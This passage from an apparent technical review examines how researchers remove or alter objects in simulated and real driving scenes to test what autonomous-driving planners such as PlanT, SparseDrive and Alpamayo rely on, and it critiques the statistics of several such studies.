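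In a simulator, researchers can decide in advance which road user will be the hazard. For *RiskBench*, Kung, Yang and colleagues (2023) scripted scenes in CARLA and had two people act them out, one driving the ego vehicle and the other controlling the hazard. They then added traffic whose paths never interfered with the ego vehicle's. Varying the weather, lighting and traffic produced 6,916 scenarios, some with no hazard.

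Kung and colleagues compared ten methods by F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the hazards and raises few false alarms. The 2020 removal method scored 33.4, while a rule that flags everything within 10 m scored 53.6. The distance rule raised more false alarms in scenes without a hazard (15.2% against 4.7%), but removal found only 21% of the hazards in collision scenes. They attribute the missed hazards to weak supervision. The definition of risk may also contribute, since a driver who doesn't notice a hazard doesn't react to it, so the method has no change in behaviour to explain.

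The removal method was also unstable. It identified the hazard correctly throughout the last second before the critical moment in only 6.9% of cases.

In *Potential Fields as Scene Affordance for Behavior Change-Based Visual Risk Object Identification*, Pao, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that earlier removal methods often flagged harmless vehicles, such as cars in the opposite lane. They converted the camera images into a map seen from above, on which vehicles, pedestrians and road lines repel the ego vehicle and its destination attracts it. To remove a car, they delete its repulsive force, so there is no hole in the image to fill. Their method improved F1 on RiskBench by 20.3% over the 2020 method.

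*RiskWorld* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has the best result so far on the benchmark, with an F1 of 63.0 and 2.1% false alarms. It predicts how each object will move relative to the ego vehicle over the next three seconds and scores the danger from that, without removing any objects. Unlike the removal methods, it needs labelled risk objects for training. It finds dangers better than those methods do, but its scores don't measure what any particular driving network relies on.

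RiskBench does include one scene intervention on a planner, which hides everything except the objects that a method has flagged and then lets the planner drive. When the planner saw only the true hazard, it collided in 0.4% of scenes with a moving hazard and 5.3% of scenes with an obstacle. With the objects flagged by the 2020 removal method, the rates were 9.7% and 39.4%, and with those flagged by RiskWorld they were 1.1% and 24.2%. Unlike removing a single object, which tests whether the planner needs it, this intervention tests whether the flagged objects are enough for the planner to avoid a collision. A method can do well on this test by flagging many objects, so its false alarms matter as well as its collision rates.

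The known answers cover only one hazard per scene and ignore any others, as *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out. Fu and Chen (2026) therefore built about 1,000 simulated scenarios that can contain several hazards at once (*Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction*).

### Road users worth watching

A driver should also watch some road users that don't yet affect the car's path. *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (Gupta, Biswas and colleagues, 2023) showed people 409 short simulated drives, seen from above, and asked which vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they took over the car. At least five people judged each drive, and an object counted as important if three or more marked it.

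Gupta and colleagues ran their removals on LAV, a network that plans the ego vehicle's path. They deleted the laser-scanner points belonging to one vehicle and measured how far LAV's planned positions moved. Ranking objects by this score gave an average precision of 0.466, where 1 means all the important objects come first. Ranking them by closeness to the ego vehicle gave 0.630.

Removal does poorly here because a car driving steadily in the next lane may not affect the current plan, even though it would be dangerous if it swerved. The researchers therefore added a second score by altering each vehicle's predicted path so that it braked hard, sped up or changed lanes, then checking whether it would come too close to the ego vehicle. They also tried the same manoeuvres for the ego vehicle. Combining the two scores raised average precision to 0.710. The second score compares paths without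 running LAV on a changed scene, so it measures possible danger rather than what LAV relies on. For pedestrians, they used distance alone, which matched people's judgements almost perfectly (0.996).

In one scene, LAV planned to slow down after the researchers removed a truck. Gupta and colleagues count this as a failure because the planning error led to the wrong importance score for the truck. The result is still useful for testing LAV, because it exposes a response to the truck that makes little sense for safe driving.

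## What do tests on object lists and internal object features show?

Changing one number in an object list can move a parked car half a metre to the left without leaving editing artefacts. Tests on such lists have shown that planners with good benchmark scores can respond to things that merely accompany a hazard, such as the traffic cones at a construction site.

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) describe an early example from Waymo. Their network receives drawings of the scene from above, with boxes for other road users and a road map that includes stop signs. They removed a stop sign by not drawing it. The network drove through 20 simulated scenes with and without stop signs, and 20 with and without other vehicles, and behaved correctly in all of them.

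Stop signs were worth testing because the network also receives the car's past positions, so it could have learned to continue braking that had already begun instead of responding to the sign. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues left out the past positions in half of the training examples. The test suggests that their final network didn't have this problem. However, they removed only things that should affect driving, so the test couldn't show whether the network also relied on irrelevant things.

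### A planner built for editing

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built *PlanT 2.0*, a planner for the CARLA simulator, so that they could edit its input in many more ways. The planner receives a list of objects, each with a class, a speed and a bounding box (position, size and orientation). The classes are vehicles, emergency vehicles, pedestrians, static objects, stop signs and traffic lights. The planner also receives a coarse map of the surrounding road, the next 20 m of the route and the speed limit, but not its own speed. A traffic light is listed as a box on the stop line only while it is red or yellow, so turning it green is the same edit as deleting it.

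PlanT returns a steering path and eight positions over the next two seconds. It learned from about 500,000 examples of driving by PDM-Lite, a program with hand-written rules and full access to the simulator's state. PlanT scores 92.4 to PDM-Lite's 97.0 on Bench2Drive's short routes, but only 28.6 to PDM-Lite's 61.55 on CARLA's much longer validation routes. PlanT's object list makes it easy to check whether attention weights pick out the objects that matter, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did.

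### Cones, angles and speed limits

Gerstenecker and colleagues first altered a construction site that blocked the car's lane. PlanT normally changes lanes to pass it. When they moved the site to the opposite lane, PlanT still planned to leave the car's lane, which was now clear. It also adjusted its path for a site beside the road. When they left the large warning sign in the lane and deleted only the cones behind it, PlanT planned to drive straight on.

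PlanT therefore treats the cones as a signal to change lanes, almost regardless of where they stand. The training data lacked variety. All the static objects in PlanT's list came from construction sites, which always included cones, and PDM-Lite made nearly the same lane change every time. When the researchers placed the car unusually close to the site, PlanT didn't steer any more sharply, and its path ran into the obstacle.

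Another shortcut depends on the direction the ego vehicle is facing. In four scenes, an obstacle blocks the lane and oncoming traffic makes it unsafe to pass, so PlanT should wait. The researchers rotated the ego vehicle in place and changed nothing else. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed.

PDM-Lite pulls out only when the road is clear, and the training data contains only successful drives, so a car in that data that has begun to turn can always continue safely. PlanT seems to have learned to treat the car's angle as evidence that the road is clear, much as other networks keep braking because they are already braking. The researchers had already included training examples with the ego vehicle slightly shifted and rotated, which weakened the shortcut but didn't remove it.

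They also varied the distance to a parked car that was about to pull out. Down to 6 m, PlanT planned to drive more slowly the closer the car was, as it should. Below 6 m, it planned to drive at 36 km/h, which would cause a collision. PlanT had never encountered a car that pulled out so late, because CARLA times this manoeuvre to the ego vehicle's speed. PlanT can cause a late pull-out itself when it drives. It recognises the scene from the unusual arrangement of parked cars and brakes before anything moves, which delays the parked car.

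In a scene with a crossing pedestrian, raising the speed limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h moved the planned stopping point closer to the pedestrian. PlanT doesn't receive the car's speed as an input, so it apparently treats a high limit as a sign that the car is moving fast and needs a long distance to stop. A slow-moving car that followed such a plan could keep going without braking, or even accelerate. The error comes from both the missing speed input and the data, in which high limits go with fast driving. However, adding the car's speed as an input made PlanT drive worse in preliminary tests, which the researchers attribute to causal confusion.

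These edits show what PlanT relies on in particular scenes, but not how often it fails, since most of the results are single examples. The explanations based on training data are plausible but untested. To test the explanation about cones, researchers would have to add construction sites without cones to the data, retrain PlanT and repeat the edit. Gerstenecker and colleagues leave such retraining to future work. They also note that some failures may be specific to CARLA or PDM-Lite, and that PlanT receives perfect information about the objects around it. They still expect their conclusions to apply to sensor-based networks in CARLA, because the faults come mainly from the data and from PDM-Lite.

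Editing a list also can't expose a failure caused by something missing from the list. On some rural roads, PlanT repeatedly hit a fence because its input doesn't include fences.

### The same edits in closed loop

A few months later, the same team tested sensor-based networks in *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), using 100 pairs of simulated routes. The routes in each pair share the same location and traffic but differ in one deliberate change. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines CARLA's driving score with the share of routes that a network completes successfully.

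Removing the cones from construction sites lowered PlanT's score from 100 to 0, which confirms the open-loop result. PlanT also swerved around a single mailbox on the centre line, even though the mailbox didn't block its lane. Removing the main warning sign lowered the score of TransFuser++, which uses cameras and a laser scanner, from 33 to 0. The same change lowered the score of SimLingo, which uses only a camera, from 76 to 56.

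The researchers infer from this difference that TransFuser++ relies on the construction site's pattern in the laser data. The difference is weak evidence for this, because the two networks differ in many other ways. A direct test would remove the sign from the laser data and leave it in the camera images. The results still show that sensor-based networks can also depend on incidental parts of a construction site, and that networks trained in the same simulator can depend on different parts.

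In another edit, an ordinary car replaced an emergency vehicle that takes the ego vehicle's right of way. Collisions increased noticeably for PlanT and SimLingo. Both networks appear to have learned that only emergency vehicles fail to give way.

### Deleting road users that shouldn't matter

Recorded traffic also comes as object lists. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used recordings from Waymo's cars to test networks that forecast where the recording car will go. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as causal if any of them thought it influenced the car. On average, only 13% of road users counted as causal.

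The researchers then deleted different groups of road users and measured how much the forecast error changed in each scene, whether up or down. Each network makes six forecasts, and the error is the average distance between the car's recorded path and the closest forecast. The table gives averages over all the networks.

| Road users deleted | Average size of the change in error |
|---|---|
| All causal ones | 0.145 m |
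| All non-causal ones | 0.131 m |
| As many non-causal ones as there are causal ones | 0.051 m |
| All stationary ones | 0.089 m |

Deleting the non-causal road users changed the error by 25% to 38% of its original size, depending on the network, when it should have made no difference. The error changed little in most scenes, but it changed by more than 1 m in some and by as much as 8 m in a few. The networks still relied more on the causal road users, since deleting them changed the error nearly three times as much as deleting the same number of others.

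Averaging the error across scenes hides most of this effect. Removing all the non-causal road users raised the average error of a network called MultiPath++ only from 0.376 to 0.395 m, because the error fell in 43% of scenes, offsetting much of the increase in others. The average size of the change, whether up or down, was 0.141 m.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the networks use other cars to infer where the road goes. After the deletions, some forecasts no longer followed the road, even though the input still included the map. The deletions also create unusually empty scenes, so part of the effect may come from the emptiness rather than the loss of any particular car. Training on emptier scenes, made by randomly deleting stationary road users, lowered the average change for one version of MultiPath++ from 0.226 to 0.183 m and also reduced its original error.

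A tester can also start with an empty road and add one road user at a time, as Lusvarghi and colleagues did with Autoware. When several road users would each be enough to make the vehicle stop, this method identifies them, while deleting one at a time misses them. But it overlooks road users that matter only in combination. For example, an oncoming car may have no effect on an otherwise empty road but determine what the ego vehicle does when a parked van forces it into the oncoming lane.

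### Object features inside camera-based planners

The object vectors inside camera-based planners are the closest equivalent to such a list. In SparseDrive, each detected road user has a vector called an agent query. It holds information gathered from the images, and later layers use it to estimate the road user's position, speed and class. Other planners build a grid of bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, where each cell's vector describes a patch of ground. A car has no entry of its own in such a grid, and information about it can spread over many cells.

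In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested DriveInsight, a CARLA planner that receives BEV features and separate inputs such as a list of obstacles and the state of the traffic lights. They set one input at a time to zero and let the planner drive.

| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| Obstacle list | 94.86 |
| BEV features | 51.66 |
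| Traffic lights | 49.74 |
| Target point | 32.64 |
| Detailed route | 20.64 |

The paper concludes that the obstacle list has little influence on the final plan. The planner may still use information about obstacles, because the BEV features also contain it. To measure the planner's reliance on a particular obstacle, a tester would have to remove it from both inputs at once.

The navigation results depended heavily on the kind of edit. The target point is a more distant goal, and the route is a dense series of points leading towards it. Setting either to zero ruined the driving, but redirecting only one changed the car's behaviour little. The car followed a false route only when the researchers redirected both. The planner handles missing information differently from a conflict between the two inputs.

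### Judging whether the reliance is reasonable

*CADET*, the method of Guo and colleagues, removes agent queries from SparseDrive and then estimates which of them should matter. It runs the image, detection and map layers once and stores their output. It then sets one object's query to zero, reruns only the planning layers and measures how far the plan moves. The object's influence, I, is this distance divided by the largest such movement in the same frame, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

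The program next calculates whether the object could physically affect the ego vehicle:

ρ = c · max(π, τ) · w

Here c is the detector's confidence, π measures how far the object's expected path overlaps the ego vehicle's, τ increases as a collision gets closer in time, and w is a weight for the type of road user. An object's suspicion score is then

PCR = I · (1 − ρ)

The program sets the score to zero if ρ is at least 0.6, and flags the object if the score exceeds 0.5. The full formula also has a factor for influence that varies with conditions such as the weather, but this variation cannot be estimated from a single frame.

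Suppose removing the car ahead moves the plan furthest, so its I is 1, and removing a van parked well off the road moves the plan 80% as far, so its I is 0.8. If ρ is 0.8 for the car and 0.05 for the van, the car's score is zero and the van's is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so the program flags only the van.

The physical score is a crude guide to good driving. A child standing still on the kerb isn't in the car's path or on course for a collision, so both π and τ can be zero. The extra weight for pedestrians then makes no difference, and the program could flag a network's sensible caution as a shortcut. I is relative to the largest response in the frame, so an irrelevant object can also score highly when every response is tiny.

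The test on real images is very small, covering 81 frames, or about 40 seconds of driving at the dataset's rate of two labelled frames per second. These frames contain 4,016 queries, but the queries are far from independent because those from neighbouring frames often represent the same road users.

Removing a physically relevant road user changed the plan 9.5 times as much, on average, as removing an irrelevant one (a relative change of 0.046 against 0.005). The most influential irrelevant object in each frame had an average effect of 0.048. Guo and colleagues compare this with the 0.046 average for relevant objects and conclude that SparseDrive sometimes relies on an irrelevant object as much as on a relevant one. This comparison makes irrelevant objects look more important because it sets the largest of many values in each frame against an ordinary average. A fairer comparison would use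 the most influential relevant object in each frame.

The program can also mask the flagged queries and plan again, which raised a measure of stability from 0.887 to 0.896. The measure favours this masking because it uses the same physical score to decide which objects shouldn't matter. The researchers acknowledge that the measured gain is only an upper bound on the benefit.

The stronger evidence for *CADET* comes from 400 synthetic scenes and an artificial planner with built-in shortcuts, such as braking for mailboxes. Of the objects that *CADET* flagged, 95% were real shortcuts, and it found 89% of all the shortcuts. Only 34% of the objects flagged by influence alone were real shortcuts. *CADET* can thus find shortcuts when each object has its own entry. *CausalVAD* intervenes on similar vectors during training to try to prevent shortcuts.

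### What remains after an object's vector is gone

In a camera-based planner, the query vector for one road user can contain information about others. If a lead car brakes and the car beside it swerves, the second car's query may contain information about the first, because queries can exchange information before planning begins. The lead car may also affect the map features by hiding part of the lane markings.

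*CADET* leaves these traces in place because it reuses the stored detection and map features. If the plan barely changes after *CADET* zeroes the lead car's query, the planning layers may still be getting information about that car from elsewhere. The test therefore measures reliance on one vector, which can be much less than the network's reliance on the car. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar problem in image classifiers, which keep using visual cues after researchers remove them.

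Zeroing a query can also change the plan for reasons unrelated to the road user. Planning layers often combine queries through attention, which gives each query a score s and a share of the total equal to exp(s) / Σ exp(s). If the lead car has a score of 2 and two other cars have scores of 0, their shares are about 79%, 11% and 11%. In a simple attention layer, zeroing the lead car's query sets its score to 0, so the empty query still gets 33% of the attention and the other two cars' shares rise to 33% each. Deleting the query would give them 50% each.

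Editing a vector in an earlier layer and recomputing everything after it can reduce both problems. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) changes the vector of one surrounding vehicle so that its predicted path crosses the ego vehicle's, then checks whether the plan changes to avoid that vehicle. The other 127 vectors in that layer stay the same, but the later layers can respond to the edit. An altered vector may also differ less from the network's usual vectors than a row of zeros does. But information that spread to other vectors before the edited layer remains.

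A tester can estimate the leakage by also removing the road user from the scene and comparing how far the plan moves in each case. If the plan moves 5 m when a car is removed from a simulated street but only 1 m when its query is removed, the planner probably gets much of its information about that car from somewhere other than the query.

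## What do released driving models do when an object is erased from real camera images?

Driving models with public weights usually change their plans only a little when a tester erases one object from a real camera image, and having a pedestrian in the image seldom makes their plans safer. Two studies from 2026 support this. Yang and colleagues compared six models in scenes with a pedestrian close to the car's path. Panda and colleagues tested one model by erasing every detected object, one at a time, from 210 street scenes.

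### Six models and one erased pedestrian

Yang and colleagues' test, the Check-Up, covers six models. LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 build a bird's-eye view of the road. The first two use a front camera, and DiffusionDriveV2 adds a laser scanner. The other three, SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5, are based on vision-language models.

To erase a pedestrian, the researchers projected the person's labelled 3D box into the front image, traced the person's outline with a segmentation model and filled in that area with an inpainting model. For DiffusionDriveV2, they also deleted the lidar points inside the box. They edited only the front camera, so they kept only frames in which no other camera showed the pedestrian. An independent detector still found the person in 8.5% of the edited images.

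Each model planned from the original image, the image without the pedestrian and a darkened, night-style image. F is how far erasing the pedestrian shifts the plan, and I is how far darkening the image shifts it. The researchers count a response as avoidance only if F is at least 0.5 m, the average clearance to the pedestrian is at least 0.5 m greater with the pedestrian in the image, and F is larger than I.

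Suppose the car is moving at 4 m/s and a pedestrian is standing 8 m ahead. If the network brakes at 2 m/s² when the pedestrian is in the image and keeps its speed when the pedestrian is erased, F is 2.1 m and the clearance gain is 1.7 m. Gentle braking to a stop easily meets both distance conditions. If the network brakes at only 0.5 m/s², F still reaches 0.5 m, but the planned path runs into the pedestrian and the clearance gain is 0.15 m.

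### How often seeing the pedestrian led to avoidance

The researchers applied this definition to six models in 246 Singapore scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. At the recorded speeds, 35 of the 1,476 model-scene pairs counted as avoidance. This low number means little by itself, because the recorded car was standing still in most of the scenes, and staying put is usually right with or without the pedestrian.

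They therefore ran every scene again with the speed input set to 4 m/s and 8 m/s, which gave 4,428 cases in total. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian came within 1 m of where the person actually walked. Only 15 of these (1.9%) showed avoidance. The researchers had no model plans for darkened images at the two added speeds, so they dropped the comparison with I. Including it could only have lowered the count. For every model, the median gain in clearance was at most 0.03 m.

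When plans did move, they often moved the wrong way. The researchers counted 121 cases of movement at the recorded speeds. Seeing the pedestrian increased the clearance in 43 of them and reduced it in 42. SimLingo's plan moved in more scenes than the other five models' plans combined, towards the pedestrian in 32 scenes and away in 13. DiffusionDrive responded rarely but in the right direction, with a median gain in clearance of 2.16 m.

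### Planning short, yielding and overreacting

Yang and colleagues compared the models in more detail on 236 nuScenes frames recorded in Boston and Singapore. Their exposure score divides the distance a model plans to cover by the distance the human driver covered in the same 2.5 seconds. A model with low exposure can avoid pedestrians simply by not going far.

Hazard sensitivity measures how much safer the plan becomes when the model sees the pedestrian:

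HS = ¼ [ΔA + ΔC + ΔT + tanh(ΔS / 1 m)]

Each Δ is the value with the pedestrian in view minus the value without. A is 1 if the plan avoids contact and 0 otherwise. C is the closest clearance in metres, limited to between 0 and 1. T is the share of the 2.5 seconds that passes before the clearance first drops below 1 m, and S is the average clearance. The tanh function keeps the last term between −1 and 1. In the example above, braking at 2 m/s² gives an HS of 0.84. The researchers compute the score only where the plan made without the pedestrian in view comes within 1 m of that person.

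Where that plan stays at least 1 m away, they compute specificity instead:

SP = exp(−F / 0.5 m)

A plan that doesn't move scores 1, and a plan that moves 0.4 m scores 0.45. A network that ignores pedestrians completely would score a perfect 1, so specificity is meaningful only alongside hazard sensitivity. Specificity also treats every response as an error, so a model would lose points for slowing down for someone standing 1.2 m from the car's path, even though that is sensible driving.

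| Model | Exposure | Hazard sensitivity | Specificity | Average F ÷ average I | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible / erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 7.6% / 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 9.9% / 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 3.1% / 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 40.5% / 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 32.1% / 29.8% |
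| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 11.2% / 11.2% |

Hazard sensitivity is close to zero for all six models. If the human driver's path replaces the plan made with the pedestrian in view, the score is 0.57. That figure is only a rough reference, because the human's path differs from a model's plan for many other reasons. The models' hazard sensitivity also doesn't rise with the danger, and for five of the six it is slightly lower in scenes that call for harder braking.

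Erasing the pedestrian changed the collision rate by less than 4 percentage points for every model. SimLingo collided only when the pedestrian was erased in 21 cases and only when the pedestrian was visible in 30. The researchers conclude that collisions depend on how far a model plans to drive, not on what it perceives. Planned distance explains SimLingo's high collision rate well, but AutoVLA collides nearly three times as often as Alpamayo-1.5 despite planning a slightly shorter distance, so something else must also matter.

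Darkening the image moved every model's plan further, on average, than erasing the pedestrian did. In the darkened scenes, planned speed rose 37% for DiffusionDrive, 16% for SimLingo and 12% for LTF, and their plans passed 0.24 to 0.47 m closer to the pedestrian. A careful driver would slow down and leave the pedestrian more room. DiffusionDriveV2's planned speed fell 8%, perhaps because the model also uses laser data, which darkening the image doesn't change.

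### Benchmark ranks and pedestrians

A model's overall benchmark rank was a poor predictor of how it behaved near pedestrians. On all 783 Singapore scenes in the NAVSIM test set, AutoVLA had the best overall score of the six models. On the 246 scenes with a pedestrian nearby, it came fifth, and DiffusionDriveV2 fell from third to last. Map rules account for 95% of the spread in the models' overall scores.

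The researchers also ranked the models by how often they stayed at least 1.5 seconds away from the pedestrian in the Singapore scenes. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.09 with the NAVSIM ranking and 0.43 with the ranking by distance error on nuScenes. The correlation was higher with specificity measured in Boston (0.83) and with the rate at which plans collided with pedestrians on nuScenes (0.81). That collision rate can be measured without edited images, so the edits are more useful for explaining a model's behaviour than for predicting which model will keep its distance from pedestrians.

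With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of these correlations is firm evidence. The changes in rank within NAVSIM are more informative, because they show directly that a model can score well overall and still behave poorly near pedestrians.

### Do the results hold in another city?

To test this, Yang and colleagues scored the models on 88 frames from Boston, then registered seven predictions before computing any results for the 148 frames from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The test covers five models because they added Alpamayo-1.5 too late to register predictions for it.

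| Prediction for Singapore | Result |
|---|---|
| Darkening moves every plan more than erasing the pedestrian | Held |
| The models keep their order by exposure | Held (rank correlation 0.90) |
| The models keep their order by specificity, with SimLingo lowest | Held (0.60, exactly the threshold) |
| SimLingo collides most, at nearly the same rate with or without the pedestrian | Held |
| Hazard sensitivity stays below 0.15, including the margin of error | Failed for two models |
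| More than 70% of scores stay within their Boston margins of error | Failed (60%) |
| Models whose plans shift in less similar directions under the two edits change less between cities | Failed (the opposite happened) |

The result for specificity is weak, since five models in random order would meet that prediction about 9% of the time. The failure on hazard sensitivity is also less serious than it looks, because although DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 scored only 0.09 and 0.11 in Singapore, the sample was too small to rule out values up to 0.18 and 0.20. A developer could reasonably assume that the models' ranking by exposure in one city holds in the other, but not that the exact scores do.

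The researchers then estimated how many frames each finding needs by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the 170 frames that all six models could use. Fourteen frames are enough to show that darkening has a larger effect than the pedestrian. For the four models whose exposure is far from 1, 51 frames are enough to show that it differs from the human driver's. Showing that hazard sensitivity differs from zero takes between 57 and 1,326 frames, because few frames contain a pedestrian who requires a reaction. These numbers may be too low for a new site, because several frames come from the same drive and resemble one another, so 14 frames provide less information than 14 separate encounters would.

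### How far to trust the 1.9%

The count of 15 in 787 depends heavily on the replayed speeds. In a replay at 8 m/s, the images usually still come from a stationary car. By default, Alpamayo-1.5 takes four frames from each camera, covering 0.4 seconds, and 16 past positions of the car, according to NVIDIA's model description, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026). In such a replay, the frames would show a motionless street while the speed input indicated a moving car.

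That speed input strongly influences the model's plan. In 273 real scenes with an object ahead, Cercola and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the car's speed and the distance Alpamayo-1.5 planned to cover, but almost none (0.01) between that planned distance and the distance to the object. Most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb that didn't require braking, so the near-zero correlation isn't alarming by itself. But imposing a speed of 8 m/s gives the model a strong cue to keep going, which may suppress a response it would otherwise make.

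At the recorded speeds, 1 of 53 cases showed avoidance, also 1.9%. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the added speeds didn't change the rate. But with only 53 cases, the true rate could be as high as 10%. A larger set of natural examples would be hard to collect, because Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of nuScenes frames in which a car was approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed.

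The test is also open loop, so a model that brakes late would look the same as one that never brakes. Some evidence suggests that Alpamayo-1.5's weak response persists in closed loop. Cercola and colleagues let the model drive towards a car stopped in its lane. In the 24 scenes where it had to brake, it slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the car in 13. It may respond differently to pedestrians.

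Other evidence suggests that open-loop tests can understate how much a model uses its cameras. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that removed all images from the model Impromptu-VLA. Its open-loop error rose by only 7.1%, while its closed-loop safety score fell by 14.6%. These percentages measure different things, and the model collided in 77% of closed-loop runs even with its images. The safety score also fell further with heavily blurred images (31.5%) than with none, so the size of the drop doesn't directly measure reliance on vision.

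Unfamiliar data may also have affected the results. SimLingo learned to drive in the CARLA simulator, so its poor performance may come partly from the move to real images. The three bird's-eye-view planners learned from the data behind NAVSIM, and the researchers had to crop the nuScenes images to fit them. When a company is choosing a model for a new city, the test should include the effect of this mismatch. The NAVSIM results are better evidence of what a model relies on under normal conditions, because only SimLingo was outside its training data there.

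### Erasing everything, one object at a time

Panda and colleagues tested many kinds of object instead of choosing pedestrians in advance. From each of 210 nuScenes scenes, they took the front-camera frame with the most detected objects. They used a generative image editor to make 3,062 edited images, each with one object missing, and called the resulting dataset Counter-nuScenes. They ran Alpamayo 1 on every image with three random seeds and measured how far its average plan moved between the original and edited images.

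| Object erased | Number | Average displacement | Range of the middle half | Share that moved the plan most in their scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 0.09–0.76 m | 19.1% |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 m | 0.12–1.00 m | 0% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 0.09–0.70 m | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 0.07–0.62 m | 7.7% |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 0.06–0.64 m | 7.9% |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.40 m | 0.06–0.57 m | 3.6% |
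| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 0.05–0.39 m | 5.0% |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.28 m | 0.03–0.32 m | 0% |

A few large responses raise these averages. Erasing a car moved the plan by less than 0.4 m in three-quarters of cases, but by 7.8 m in one. If objects were ranked at random, about 6.9% would rank first in their scene. Buses and trucks ranked first far more often than that, and people and traffic lights only slightly more often.

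For comparison, when Manalu and colleagues blanked the same model's cameras, its plans moved by 3.24 m on average. Erasing a person therefore had about 14% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The comparison is rough because Manalu and colleagues used different recordings and all of the model's usual cameras. They call the model Alpamayo-R1, its name before January 2026 (NVIDIA, *LLM Info*, 2026).

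Erasing larger objects tended to move the plan more. The objects with the greatest effect in their scenes covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for those ranked second. A large object is often close to the car, where it should affect driving, but erasing it also requires a larger edit. Across all objects, the correlation between size and how far the plan moved was weak (0.22). Size can't be the whole explanation, because traffic lights had a greater average effect than cars despite being much smaller.

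The colour of the light also seemed to matter. Erasing a red light moved the plan by 0.76 m on average, and erasing a green one moved it by 0.23 m. One would expect this from a model that stops for red lights, since removing a green light gives no reason to change a plan to drive on. But the researchers could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights, and displacement alone doesn't show whether the car planned to drive off once the red light was gone.

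### Why the rankings change from run to run

Panda and colleagues ranked the objects in each scene by displacement. Only 39.7% of the objects in the top three stayed there across seeds, and only 14.6% kept their exact rank. (The 39.7% comes from the paper's table, but its text gives 14.6% for the same share.) Of all objects, 34.1% stayed within two places of their original rank. Ranking by displacement at the end of the plan instead of average displacement gave almost the same results.

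The rankings still contain some information. If the order were random, an object in the top three of one run would be in the top three of both other runs only about 5% of the time in a scene with 14 objects, which is close to the average here.

The researchers interpret the instability as a sign that the model rarely relies on a single object. In a scene with two red lights and a person on the crossing, for example, removing any one of them leaves two other reasons to stop. Random variation in the sampled plans would also make the rankings unstable. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how far the average plan moves between seeds when the image stays the same, which the study doesn't report.

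Its absence also affects the averages for each class. Averaging over hundreds of objects doesn't remove the noise, because a displacement is never negative, so random shifts in opposite directions don't cancel. Some of the 0.35 m for cars may therefore be noise. The differences between classes are more reliable, but only if the noise is similar in all scenes. It may not be at red lights, where some sampled plans could wait and others drive off. Erasing an irrelevant object from the same red-light scenes would show how much of the 0.76 m comes from the light.

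Surprising results from individual scenes call for even more caution. In one scene, removing a tennis racket had the largest effect of any object. In another, removing a pedestrian who had already crossed had a larger effect than removing one who was stepping into the car's path. Panda and colleagues say such cases seem to be the rule, but a strange ranking is weak evidence that the model relies on objects in a strange way unless it recurs in many runs. They also found that 49.3% of removals brought the model's best plan closer to the human driver's path. They take this as evidence that the model isn't simply tracking the most dangerous road user, but random shifts would also produce a figure of about 50%.

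### What one still image can show

Alpamayo 1 normally receives short sequences of images from four cameras. Panda and colleagues gave it a single still from the front camera and set the other cameras' inputs to zero. Editing one image is much easier than editing a sequence consistently, and zeroing the other inputs ensures that the erased object doesn't remain visible in another view.

A still image can't show which way a pedestrian is walking, so a model might respond the same way to someone leaving the road and someone entering it, even if it would tell them apart in video. Without the side cameras, the model also can't see traffic approaching from outside the front view. It might then rely on the front image more than usual, because it has no other visual evidence, or less, because it falls back on the car's recent motion.

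Plans can change drastically when the images show no movement. When Cercola and colleagues gave the video-based model VaVAM the same frame repeatedly, its plans became so short that they never reached the obstacle. Alpamayo 1 may react differently, but Counter-nuScenes still ran it outside its intended set-up, because NVIDIA lists support for varying numbers of cameras only from version 1.5 onwards. The results therefore show what influences Alpamayo 1 when it has one still image, and this may differ in normal driving. A fuller test would erase the object from every frame and every camera, as Manalu and colleagues did for objects that models mentioned in their written reasoning.

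### Comparing the two studies

In both studies, how far a plan moved was a poor guide to whether it improved, so a large response to an object is not evidence that a model handles the object well.

The effect sizes can't be compared directly, because the Check-Up covers 2.5 seconds of each plan and Counter-nuScenes covers 6.4. If erasing a person makes the car 0.14 m/s faster throughout the plan, the average displacement is 0.46 m over 6.4 seconds but only 0.18 m over 2.5 seconds. The same response would match the Counter-nuScenes average for people and fall well short of the Check-Up's threshold of 0.5 m.

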